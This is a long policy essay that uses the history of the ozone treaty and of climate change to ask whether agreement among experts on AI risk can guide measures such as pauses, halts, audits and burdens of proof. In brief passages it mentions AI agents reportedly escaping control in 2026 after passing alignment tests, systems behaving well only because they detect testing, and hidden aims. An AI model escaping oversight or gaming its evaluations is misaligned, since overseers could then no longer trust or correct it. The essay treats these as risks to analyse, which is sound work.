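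Ozone is a gas that absorbs much of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. The suspected threat to it was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists invented in the 1930s. CFCs didn't burn, corrode metal or poison people, so companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and many other products.

In the early 1970s, scientists knew most of the facts they needed to see that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, but they hadn't connected them. James Lovelock, an independent scientist, had found CFCs in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Lovelock assumed they were harmless and was interested in them mainly as something useful to measure. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, worked out that chlorine could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for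 decades. This caused little alarm, because scientists thought there was hardly any free chlorine in the stratosphere.

A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found the connection. They discovered that, unlike most gases, CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere but drift slowly upwards until radiation splits them apart and releases their chlorine. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the US Senate that scientists and businesses heavily criticized the idea (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

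Some governments acted quickly anyway. Oregon banned CFC spray cans about a year after the theory became public, and a national ban followed by October 1978, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a university web page. In 1977 Congress also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a substance without proof that it had done any harm, as long as it "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the upper atmosphere and endanger the public.

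International action took longer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but didn't commit to cutting CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had missed the "ozone hole" because their computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

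The Antarctic ozone hole was alarming, but during the treaty negotiations most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that didn't fit their models and might have had a natural cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while an expedition was still in Antarctica collecting evidence. Its first results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs and halons (a related group of chemicals) were to blame.

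### Who deserves the credit

Haas argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected the timing and strictness of the rules. They gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both work out policies. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

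Haas's list of members makes this argument harder to assess. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the group as Haas describes it, includes Molina, Rowland, Stolarski and Cicerone, as well as Benedick, the chief negotiator, and another senior State Department official. Having Benedick as a member would certainly have helped the community. But if policymakers count as members, it is difficult to tell whether the experts influenced the government or the government made up its own mind. Benedick's view that science was indispensable to the treaty also comes from a participant.

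In *Ozone discourses*, the political scientist Karen Litfin (1994) puts more weight on "knowledge brokers", who carried the science to policymakers and framed it for them. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of her book, she finds the epistemic community approach incomplete. On her account, different bodies of knowledge competed, and their interpretation was critical. The science was unfinished, so someone had to persuade governments to treat the gaps as a reason for precaution rather than for waiting.

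The behaviour of European governments supports her. Their officials had access to much of the same research as the Americans, but the European Community was the main opponent of strong controls, so the research alone clearly didn't determine what governments did. Benedick blames the chemical companies, whose executives often sat on official delegations. His team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer.

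Companies also affected the outcome in other ways. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that business had a central role because ozone depletion could be solved mainly through technology. In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. The scientists might have had much less success if American industry had fought the treaty to the end.

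These explanations are fairly compatible. Litfin can be right that governments acted because someone had framed the science as a case for precaution, and Haas can be right that they learned from the science where to direct that precaution. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Ozone Layer Protection*, combines both ideas. The signatories recognise that emissions of "certain substances" can deplete ozone, and resolve to take "precautionary measures" to control those emissions.

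### What governments knew in 1987

Benedick stresses how little anyone had proved by the time of the treaty. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had actually fallen. Models gave different and sometimes contradictory forecasts each time scientists refined them, and they predicted no global depletion for at least 20 years at existing emission levels.

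The forecasts of harm also depended heavily on assumptions about business. According to Haas, the projected effects on public health were 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent. Governments therefore had no reliable figure for the damage, and some experts doubted that there would be much.

But everyone knew which chemicals were under suspicion and how they were supposed to do the damage. If Molina and Rowland were right, releasing less of the chemicals would mean less chlorine and more ozone. If they were wrong, the world would have spent a lot of money replacing useful products, but it wouldn't have harmed the ozone layer. Officials could be unsure whether there was a problem and still be confident about which way a remedy would work.

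Haas cites a United Nations meeting in 1987 at which scientists compared models' forecasts for various strategies to control CFCs. He thinks officials need this sort of information because it describes the likely consequences of their actions. Benedick emphasizes uncertainty, but he still calls an accepted "common body of data and analysis" the prerequisite for a political solution.

The treaty therefore supports precaution when experts suspect a particular cause but can't yet prove it. It offers much less support when they don't share a suspected cause. If scientists in 1974 had agreed only that modern industry might somehow ruin the atmosphere, Oregon would not have known to ban CFC spray cans.

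Agreement on the suspected causes also made it easier to correct mistakes. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak because the models had underestimated the loss of ozone. Scientists concluded that chlorine in the atmosphere would have to fall from three parts per billion to two for the Antarctic ozone to recover. Governments sped up the cuts and eventually expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90, without having to reargue what was causing the loss.

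Shared causal beliefs can also mislead experts, as they did in the same history. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from 0.6 parts per billion to about two without any visible effect, and then the ozone suddenly collapsed. No model had predicted this. The satellites' computers used those models to screen readings for credibility, so the scientists missed the best evidence of danger because of their own theory. AI experts who settled too early on one route to catastrophe could make a similar mistake, so their present disagreement has some value.

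### What alarm achieved on climate change

Climate change is a better example for people who think that thin agreement has power. *Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan 2017) argues that scientists emphasized the uncertainty in the decisive year for the issue's rise up the political agenda, whereas the usual explanation is that they reduced it. The central forecast, that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, had barely changed since 1979. At a conference in Toronto in 1988, scientists and policymakers stressed how uncertain and potentially catastrophic the consequences were, and compared them to those of a nuclear war.

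The conference helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, and the UN's framework treaty on climate change. But Allan concludes that this strategy of presenting climate change as a threat to human existence did not produce strong international action, and he doubts that continuing it will do much better.

This suggests that experts can put a danger on the agenda, and even get new institutions created, by describing a frightening and uncertain future. But the scientists had already identified the gases responsible, and the conference recommended a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2005, so this isn't a pure test of thin agreement. If anything, the result is more discouraging for AI experts, because governments did little even though climate scientists knew the cause.

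They may have done little because the remedy was expensive. Replacing the propellant in a spray can is much easier than replacing coal and oil. American experts also disagreed about what should follow from the science. The economist Thomas Schelling thought rich countries could adapt to a warmer climate, while a 1983 government report warned that unexpected changes could be catastrophic. Shared causal beliefs may be necessary for experts to guide policy, but the climate case shows they are not sufficient.

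### Whether AI has an equivalent of CFCs

Someone who wants to halt AI development could say that the most powerful AI systems are the equivalent of CFCs, because an AI catastrophe can't happen without them. Only a few companies can build these systems, just as a few large companies dominated CFC production. On this view, experts already know what to restrict and disagree only about details.

The argument works for a complete and permanent worldwide ban, if everyone obeyed it. It fails for anything less because "advanced AI" is a broad category, closer to "industrial chemicals" than to "CFCs". Molina and Rowland found that certain compounds were dangerous because they survived long enough to carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere. AI experts don't agree on which property makes a system dangerous. Some think it is a system's tendency to develop goals of its own. Others worry about what a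 system can teach a terrorist, whatever its goals are.

A CFC molecule does the same damage whoever releases it. But if AI experts are right to worry about misuse or careless developers, the danger from an AI system depends partly on who has it and what precautions they take. A rule that reduced the number of powerful systems might therefore not reduce the risk, if the people who controlled the remaining systems were more careless or more likely to misuse them.

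Another difficulty is that advanced AI may not have a harmless substitute, as CFCs did. CFCs released chlorine into the upper atmosphere, but people used them to keep food cold and clean circuit boards, and companies found other ways to do both. AT&T, for example, replaced one CFC with a cleaning fluid made partly from citrus fruit. With advanced AI, the ability to plan and solve problems better than people is both what developers want to sell and what many experts fear.

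The computing power that developers use to train a system is perhaps the closest equivalent to chlorine, since officials can measure and limit it. But scientists could explain how chlorine destroyed ozone, and later test the air to see whether the treaty was working. Computing power roughly indicates what a system can do, and better training methods can produce a more capable system with the same amount. Officials would also have trouble telling whether their limit had helped, because no instrument measures how close the world is to an AI catastrophe.

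Experts could come closer to forming an epistemic community around a single danger. Suppose biologists and AI researchers agreed that the main threat from misuse was a model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen. They would know what to test for before a release and which abilities to remove or restrict. If they also shared values, standards of evidence and a policy project, they would fit Haas's definition well. A government could take their advice on pathogens even while experts who fear a loss of control still disagreed about how it would happen.

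## Why the same worry can support opposite measures

A government that is considering a safety measure has to compare what the measure achieves with what it costs. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe if the government does nothing new, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The risk reduction, written Δp ("delta p"), is the amount by which the measure lowers p. A measure that costs c is worth taking if:

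Δp × L > c

If a testing law lowered the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent, for example, Δp would be one percentage point.

The thin consensus is about p. It also puts an upper limit on Δp, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. If p is 5 per cent, then Δp can't be more than five points, and a measure that costs more than 5 per cent of L isn't worth taking even if it works perfectly. But some measures backfire, which makes Δp negative, and in principle a terrible policy could raise the risk from 5 per cent to 100. So experts who agree on p may still disagree about how much a measure would help, or whether it would help at all.

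### A pause by one country

Suppose the leading country is thinking of pausing its AI development, and all its advisers put p at 5 per cent. Some of them think the main danger is haste, because companies are building systems faster than they can learn to make them safe. On that account, a pause gives researchers time to catch up and lowers the risk to 3 per cent. Other advisers think the main danger is a careless developer. On their account, a less careful rival overtakes the leader during the pause, and the risk rises to 6 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

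Let q be the probability that the haste account is correct. The expected risk reduction, in percentage points, is:

2q − 1 × (1 − q) = 3q − 1

This is positive only if q is above one third. The pause therefore helps, ignoring costs, if the haste account is more than half as likely as the rival account. The advisers don't have to agree on q exactly. If their estimates range from 40 to 80 per cent, they should all support the pause. If the estimates range from 20 to 60 per cent, some should support it and others should oppose it, even though nobody disputes the 5 per cent.

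The one-third threshold isn't fixed either. If the pause itself causes a loss of 0.5 per cent of L, q must exceed one half. If a careless rival would raise the risk to 9 per cent instead of 6, q must exceed two thirds even when the pause causes no loss.

Haste and careless rivals could both be dangerous at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models both dangers together, with a leading country and a rival six months behind. In the model, safety research makes every later system less dangerous, so slowing down can help. But the rival doesn't slow down, and it learns about safety only half as fast. Because the rival gets most of its early progress by copying the leader, it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that stops.

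The table shows the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and uses them as illustrations, not estimates. The race ends when a country builds AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

| Measure | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If the other country's danger continues |
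|---|---|---|
| Neither country slows down | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and uses the spare computing power to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| The leader caps the monthly risk from its own systems | 97% | 99% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk by 51 percentage points if the winner can somehow neutralise the danger from the other country, but by only 5 if it can't. The cap on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent, but it can raise the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because the cap slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up. So even with the same model and the same starting risk, slowing the leader can make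 the world much safer or more dangerous, depending on when and how it slows.

A joint pause is meant to address both haste and the risk of a careless rival. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project was calling for a temporary pause by the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* explains that under the project's "Plan A", each country could take the time it needed without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

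That depends on whether either country could cheat. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would catch up faster the later it started. At the beginning of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to reach the leader. Two years in, it would need less than six months, even though neither country had openly advanced. Even if experts no longer argued about whether a rival would overtake the leader, they would still have to settle whether inspectors could detect a secret programme in time.

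### Resilience or an international halt

The dispute over what to do about AI goes beyond whether to pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and list five strategies that people have proposed in response: strict licensing, giving defenders powerful tools early, a single global AI project, racing ahead while slowing opponents down, and stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several of these strategies conflict, and the 10 per cent figure does not help in choosing among them.

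Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, want an international halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations and required approval above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, but people could keep using today's AI.

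Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend almost the opposite in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI systems. They call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They prefer investing in resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding weaknesses in their computer systems, and companies that sell synthetic biological materials would screen their orders better. These defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

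The sides disagree mostly because they hold different beliefs about causes. Kapoor and Narayanan set out some of theirs in *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

| Question | Kapoor and Narayanan | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | People using AI for their own ends | A misaligned superintelligence, whoever builds it |
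| Would a dangerous system give itself away? | Usually, because it would have to prove itself in less important tasks first | Not reliably, and the hardest problems may appear only when people can no longer recover |
| Can governments control what developers need? | Not for long, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium | Yes, for now, because the best systems need thousands of specialised chips |
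| Can defenders keep up? | Often, if they have the same AI tools as attackers | Not against everything, because some attacks are much easier than defending against them |
| What would restrictions do? | Concentrate power and create single points of failure | Buy time to solve alignment |

Both sides expect rivals to catch up quickly with the leading AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rivals can match the best AI systems within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries halted together, they expect that someone else would catch up in a couple of years unless the coalition enforced the halt worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society should prepare for powerful AI to spread, while Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

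They also agree that limits on computing power weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take fewer than 10²². Developers could then train it without asking for approval, unless the coalition lowered its thresholds or stopped the research that was making training cheaper. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research, although they acknowledge that this is normally a bad idea. Kapoor and Narayanan see the need for ever harsher restrictions as a reason not to start imposing them.

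The evidence on whether defenders can keep up with attackers is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that freely available tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders have benefited from them. But they acknowledge that attackers briefly had the advantage when malware first spread across the internet, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. This supports Scher and colleagues' warning that attackers may have an advantage for a while even where defenders eventually win. These cases are much weaker evidence about defending against a superintelligence, which nobody has tried.

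The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 also counts against the idea that dangerous systems can be spotted early, because the agents had reportedly done reasonably well in alignment tests. But the escape exposed the danger before anyone had put the agents in charge of something vital, so Kapoor and Narayanan could say that this is how people normally discover problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that the choice depends on which danger is real. They write that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence but make other risks worse, and that releasing models openly might have the reverse effect. They describe the consequences of AI policies as uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", which means that experts don't know whether Δp is positive.

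However, some of their objections to nonproliferation are not about Δp. Lost freedom and weaker competition are serious harms, but they mostly fall well short of an AI catastrophe, so they belong in the cost, c. A government frightened enough of catastrophe could accept them. Kapoor and Narayanan also make a stronger claim, that restrictions would make catastrophe more likely. When many services rely on a few AI models, one flaw can endanger them all, and developers may give centrally controlled systems more autonomy and access to data so that those systems can make safety decisions. If that claim is right, greater fear of catastrophe is a reason to oppose the restrictions.

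### What kinds of premises divide the experts

Whether disputes like this are typical matters because experts can test beliefs about causes but not values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests had said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, including unstated ones. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises that would still divide the speakers if they settled everything else.

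In the average pair, 40.1 per cent of these root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present or past facts, and 11.1 per cent about values. The rest were about definitions. Causes and forecasts made up a much larger share of the root disagreements than of the premises, while facts and values made up a smaller share.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about a forecast (whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace) and a causal question (whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one). LeCun also finds history reassuring, arguing that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

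Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and language models might miss disagreements about values that speakers don't state. But the same method found that about a third of the disagreements over AI companions were about values, so it can detect them. Koçak and colleagues also point to an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and likewise found little moral conflict.

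A more important limitation is that the study compares optimists about existential risk with pessimists, so it mostly covers disagreements about p. Experts who share the thin consensus have already settled part of that question, and when they argue about restrictions they may disagree more about values, such as how much liberty to give up. Still, some of the causal questions are the same in both debates. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether society could recover from a disaster caused by AI, and that question is also central to the choice between resilience and a halt.

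Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can gradually settle disagreements about forecasts, that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes, and that people have to negotiate over values. If they are right, much of the dispute about AI risk could shrink, but they warn that it could become a conflict of identities first.

### Leaving the choice to politicians

Perhaps experts can be useful without agreeing on how a catastrophe would happen. They could tell a minister that a pause would lower the risk by two percentage points if the main danger is haste, but raise it by one point if the main danger is a careless rival, and let the minister decide.

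This works well when one option is best whichever account is true. It also works when the remaining disagreement is about values. If experts agreed on what a halt would achieve and what freedoms it would take away, an elected government would be the right body to decide whether to impose one.

It works badly for the pause. The minister would have to judge whether the probability of the haste account is above one third, and being elected doesn't help with that. Politics would probably determine the decision, as Haas found it did when scientific advisers were divided.

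Advice of this kind also requires more agreement than the thin consensus provides. To say that a pause would lower the risk by two points if haste is the main danger, experts need a shared account of how haste leads to catastrophe and how much extra time would help. They don't have to agree that the account is correct, so this may be easier to achieve than a thick consensus. Kapoor and Narayanan have already taken a step towards such an account by saying what nonproliferation might do in a world they don't expect.

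### When the possible loss is enormous

Another argument for acting anyway is that L is so large that even a tiny risk reduction is worth almost any sacrifice. With about 8 billion people alive, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives on average, without counting future generations.

This is a strong argument for a measure that might help and almost certainly won't make things worse. Suppose a research programme has a one in ten chance of lowering the risk by a tenth of a point, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected Δp is that same hundredth of a point. The government should probably fund it even if experts disagree about how it would help.

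The argument fails when experts don't know whether a measure would help or harm, because a large L magnifies the harm as well as the benefit. In the pause example, if the haste account has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, the pause on average lowers the risk by 0.2 points and saves 16 million lives. If the chance is 30 per cent, the pause on average raises the risk by 0.1 points and causes 8 million more deaths. As the stakes rise, the financial cost matters less and the decision depends more on which account is correct.

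Scher and colleagues' statement that a 10 per cent risk is unacceptable has the same limitation. They compare it with the nuclear industry, where governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks. This is a good reason to do something about AI, but their case for a halt also depends on the claims that defences will fail and that the coalition can find the chips.

Kapoor and Narayanan object in general to calculations with such large numbers, because people disagree about how to value lives that might exist in the far future and because treating the loss as infinite leads to absurd conclusions. Their objection is weaker here because this calculation counts only people alive now.

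### Whether waiting is any safer

If a minister waits until experts agree, the delay can also change the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that a later halt would be harder to enforce, because chips will have spread and governments may have built secret facilities. If someone had already trained a dangerous system, officials would have to control its use as well as prevent anyone from training another.

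Kapoor and Narayanan could make a similar argument for resilience. They warn in their May 2026 essay that if governments rely on restrictions and neglect other defences, the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail. So pointing out the harm from waiting is a good answer to a minister who thinks that inaction is automatically the cautious choice, but it doesn't help the minister decide which measure to hurry, since both sides can say that time is running out.

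Delaying AI development isn't automatically cautious either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when a developer should pause, leaving rivals aside. The calculation uses hazard, a measure of danger that builds up month by month. A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. For a short pause, the hazard removed per month is approximately:

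m × A − w

Here m is roughly the proportion of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard from keeping existing systems running for another month. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a month's pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the period goes on, and after nearly 16 months pausing does more harm than good, because existing systems are already dangerous and little later hazard remains for research to reduce.

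If researchers learn nothing during the pause, m is zero and the pause only adds danger. Gan points out that nobody has measured m. Experts who agree that alignment is unsolved may disagree about whether a year of extra research would achieve a great deal or almost nothing, so they could also disagree about whether to pause, even without a rival to worry about.

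## Measures that experts can support without agreeing on mechanisms

Experts who disagree about a pause may still want some of the same laws. People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One of its examples is the protection of endangered species. People can support the same law because they believe that humans have a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

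The US Sentencing Commission reached an agreement of this kind when its seven members wrote guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences instead of on either theory.

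In the opposite case, people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators may agree that a rule should provide "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to decide how large the margin should be. The thin consensus on AI is more like this, since experts agree that the danger deserves attention but disagree about the details.

Sunstein warns that agreement doesn't make a rule good. The commission, for example, may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. AI adds another difficulty, because Sunstein mostly has in mind people who disagree about values. Supporters of a law on endangered species have different reasons for caring about a species, but they all expect the law to help save it. AI experts often disagree about what a law would do. If two of them support the same measure because they expect different effects, at least one of them may be wrong about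 what it will do. The measure therefore has to work acceptably well whichever expert is right. The experts also can't rely on past practice, as the commission did, because there is none for governing superintelligence.

### Applying the idea to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same measure for different reasons, to two groups of AI policy researchers. One group worried mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the other about more advanced systems in the future. Stix and Maas thought the two could cooperate on norms for publishing research that others might misuse. One group might want such norms because criminals could use the research, and the other because of what advanced AI could do if developers released it openly.

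They recommend this approach when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement seems unlikely to end soon. They also think that researchers who quarrel in public lose influence, because officials may come to see them as interest groups instead of an epistemic community. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, as a good example. But some of the fears behind Asilomar were fairly specific, such as the accidental creation of new infectious diseases, so it doesn't show what experts can achieve when they don't suspect the same cause.

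Stix and Maas admit that these agreements are stopgaps and can be brittle. People who have never examined their differences don't know which new development will split them, and experts who rush to agree on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led them to a better one. The worst outcome, they think, is an agreement on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Everyone can sign that, but it hides their disagreements and, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests, commits nobody to anything.

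### Gathering evidence

The joint essay in Asterisk by the *AI 2027* team and the authors of *AI as Normal Technology*, who agree that alignment is unsolved, avoids the worst of that vagueness. They recommend, among other things, that:

- developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe to use;
- independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training and again at the end;
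- governments should strengthen protections for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems;
- governments should hire people with the technical expertise to follow the industry and help evaluate its models;
- nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

Most of these measures produce information, which helps explain why people with such different expectations can support them. An auditor can test the same model for hidden aims and for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, whereas a country can't both pause AI development and speed it up. Disagreement about the main danger makes the audit longer and more expensive, but it is still worth doing. However, auditors test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

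The ban on AI control of critical systems restricts what people may do, so it needs a stronger justification. It has one, because a system that controls nothing vital will do less damage if it misbehaves, whether it has developed its own goals or has an ordinary fault. The ban does little about misuse, however, since a model can give a terrorist advice without controlling a power grid.

The two sides agree on this part for current AI systems, but that agreement could also break down as the systems improve. *AI 2027* holds that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once they have been rigorously shown to be aligned or under adequate control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain one of the main jobs left for people.

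The boundary between AI helping a company and controlling it is already unclear. The authors include tech companies among the things that AI should not control, yet AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders see the change coming, but they wouldn't determine how much help amounts to control.

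### Trying to build a consensus

Experts could also set up a process for narrowing their disagreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving this job to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Researchers already produce a great deal of evidence (NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025), and the international safety report summarises much of the evidence relevant to policy. But Bommasani knew of no established process for turning that evidence into a scientific consensus on AI policy. The international AI summits are too political to do this. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to all of humanity, while her successor, JD Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety.

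Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. IPCC authors work in groups according to their expertise and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. If they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and the report can set out rival interpretations. A similar process for AI would be useful even without consensus, because it would show ministers which causal questions experts disagree about and how sharply.

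NeurIPS would have a harder task than the IPCC did. Scientists had identified the gases responsible for warming before the IPCC existed, so the panel could refine a causal belief that its members largely shared, whereas NeurIPS would have to help create one. NeurIPS members also know more about building AI than about how criminals, armies or hospitals would respond to it. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks it can manage the conflicts of interest. He wrote the proposal before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI, whose exact function was still unclear when the paper came out.

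### Testing policies against several futures

A robust measure is one that does acceptably well under each of several rival views of the future. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, looked for measures of this kind that would suit Europe. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plateau | AI improves more slowly, and open models spread |
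| Big AI | A few companies come to dominate |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and safety suffers |
| Diplomacy | An incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads countries to cooperate |
| Takeoff | AI systems automate their own development |

The team began with more than forty policies. Evaluators judged how urgent, politically feasible and hard to carry out each one was, and how well it would do across the scenarios. They also recorded their confidence in recommending each policy and picked their ten favourites. The team kept twenty policies, half of which aren't specific to AI. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

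Several measures would appeal to people with very different fears about AI. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, funding basic safety research, strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, and making open models harder to misuse. Another is developing ways for rival countries to verify how each uses its chips, which would be useful if governments ever agreed on a halt.

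Other items on the list are robust only for CFG's own purpose of strengthening Europe's strategic position. CFG wants Europe to build more computing infrastructure, attract more capital to AI companies and create a "CERN for AI" that would train its own advanced models. These measures may well serve Europe in all five scenarios, but someone who thinks haste is the main danger would still object, because the measures could add another competitor to the race.

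The scenarios differ mostly in how fast AI improves, who controls it and how countries behave, but they don't systematically vary what would cause a catastrophe. To find measures that reduce the risk, evaluators would have to score each policy under rival accounts of the danger, such as AI systems with hidden aims, misuse and careless competitors. They would then have to reject any policy that substantially raises the risk under an account they consider credible, which would probably leave fewer than twenty.

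CFG also warns against choosing only the popular policies, arguing that the full set works as a system and that adopting part of it may not bring a proportionate share of the benefits. That may be truer of industrial policy than of safety, because a government that hires experts will understand AI better even if it never trains its own model.

### Making developers prove that AI is safe

People who want a restriction normally have to explain what could go wrong without it. A law could instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to explain why nothing will go wrong. Experts with different fears might find this attractive because they wouldn't have to determine in advance which fear is right.

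The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition that experts can support without agreeing on how AI would cause a catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, nobody could build superintelligence without strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and keep the system under control. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in the organisers' own polling 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

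The institute's concerns range from lost jobs and freedoms to national security and extinction, so people can have different reasons for supporting the same measure, even a drastic one. But the burden of proof doesn't change what a ban would do. An expert who expects a ban to give the lead to careless developers in secret laboratories still has good reason to oppose it.

Lifting the ban would be harder than imposing it. Regulators sometimes approve a drug without knowing how it works, because trials show how it affects patients. Nobody could safely test a superintelligence this way, because a failure might be irreversible. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the system detects that it is being tested. Developers would therefore have to rely partly on an argument about how such systems go wrong and why theirs would not.

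Experts would judge that argument differently depending on what they feared. Some would want to inspect the system's internals for hidden aims, while others would ask who might steal it. Those who think the danger comes from society's growing dependence on AI might not accept any evidence about a single system. Experts could therefore agree that a system had been shown to be safe only if they shared beliefs about what causes catastrophe, or if the system counted as safe under every important account of the danger.

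Experts could also agree that a system was safe for incompatible reasons. One might trust a new alignment method, while another, like LeCun, might never have believed that intelligent machines would seek power. Their agreement would technically count towards a consensus, but it would rest on no more knowledge of mechanisms than the thin consensus on danger does. The statement's wording doesn't make clear whether that would be enough. If Bommasani is right, there is also no established body that could announce a consensus.

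Supporters of the ban may see this as an advantage, arguing that perhaps nobody should build something capable of ending humanity if experts can't agree that it is safe. But then supporters should defend a ban that could last indefinitely and explain how governments would enforce it for that long.

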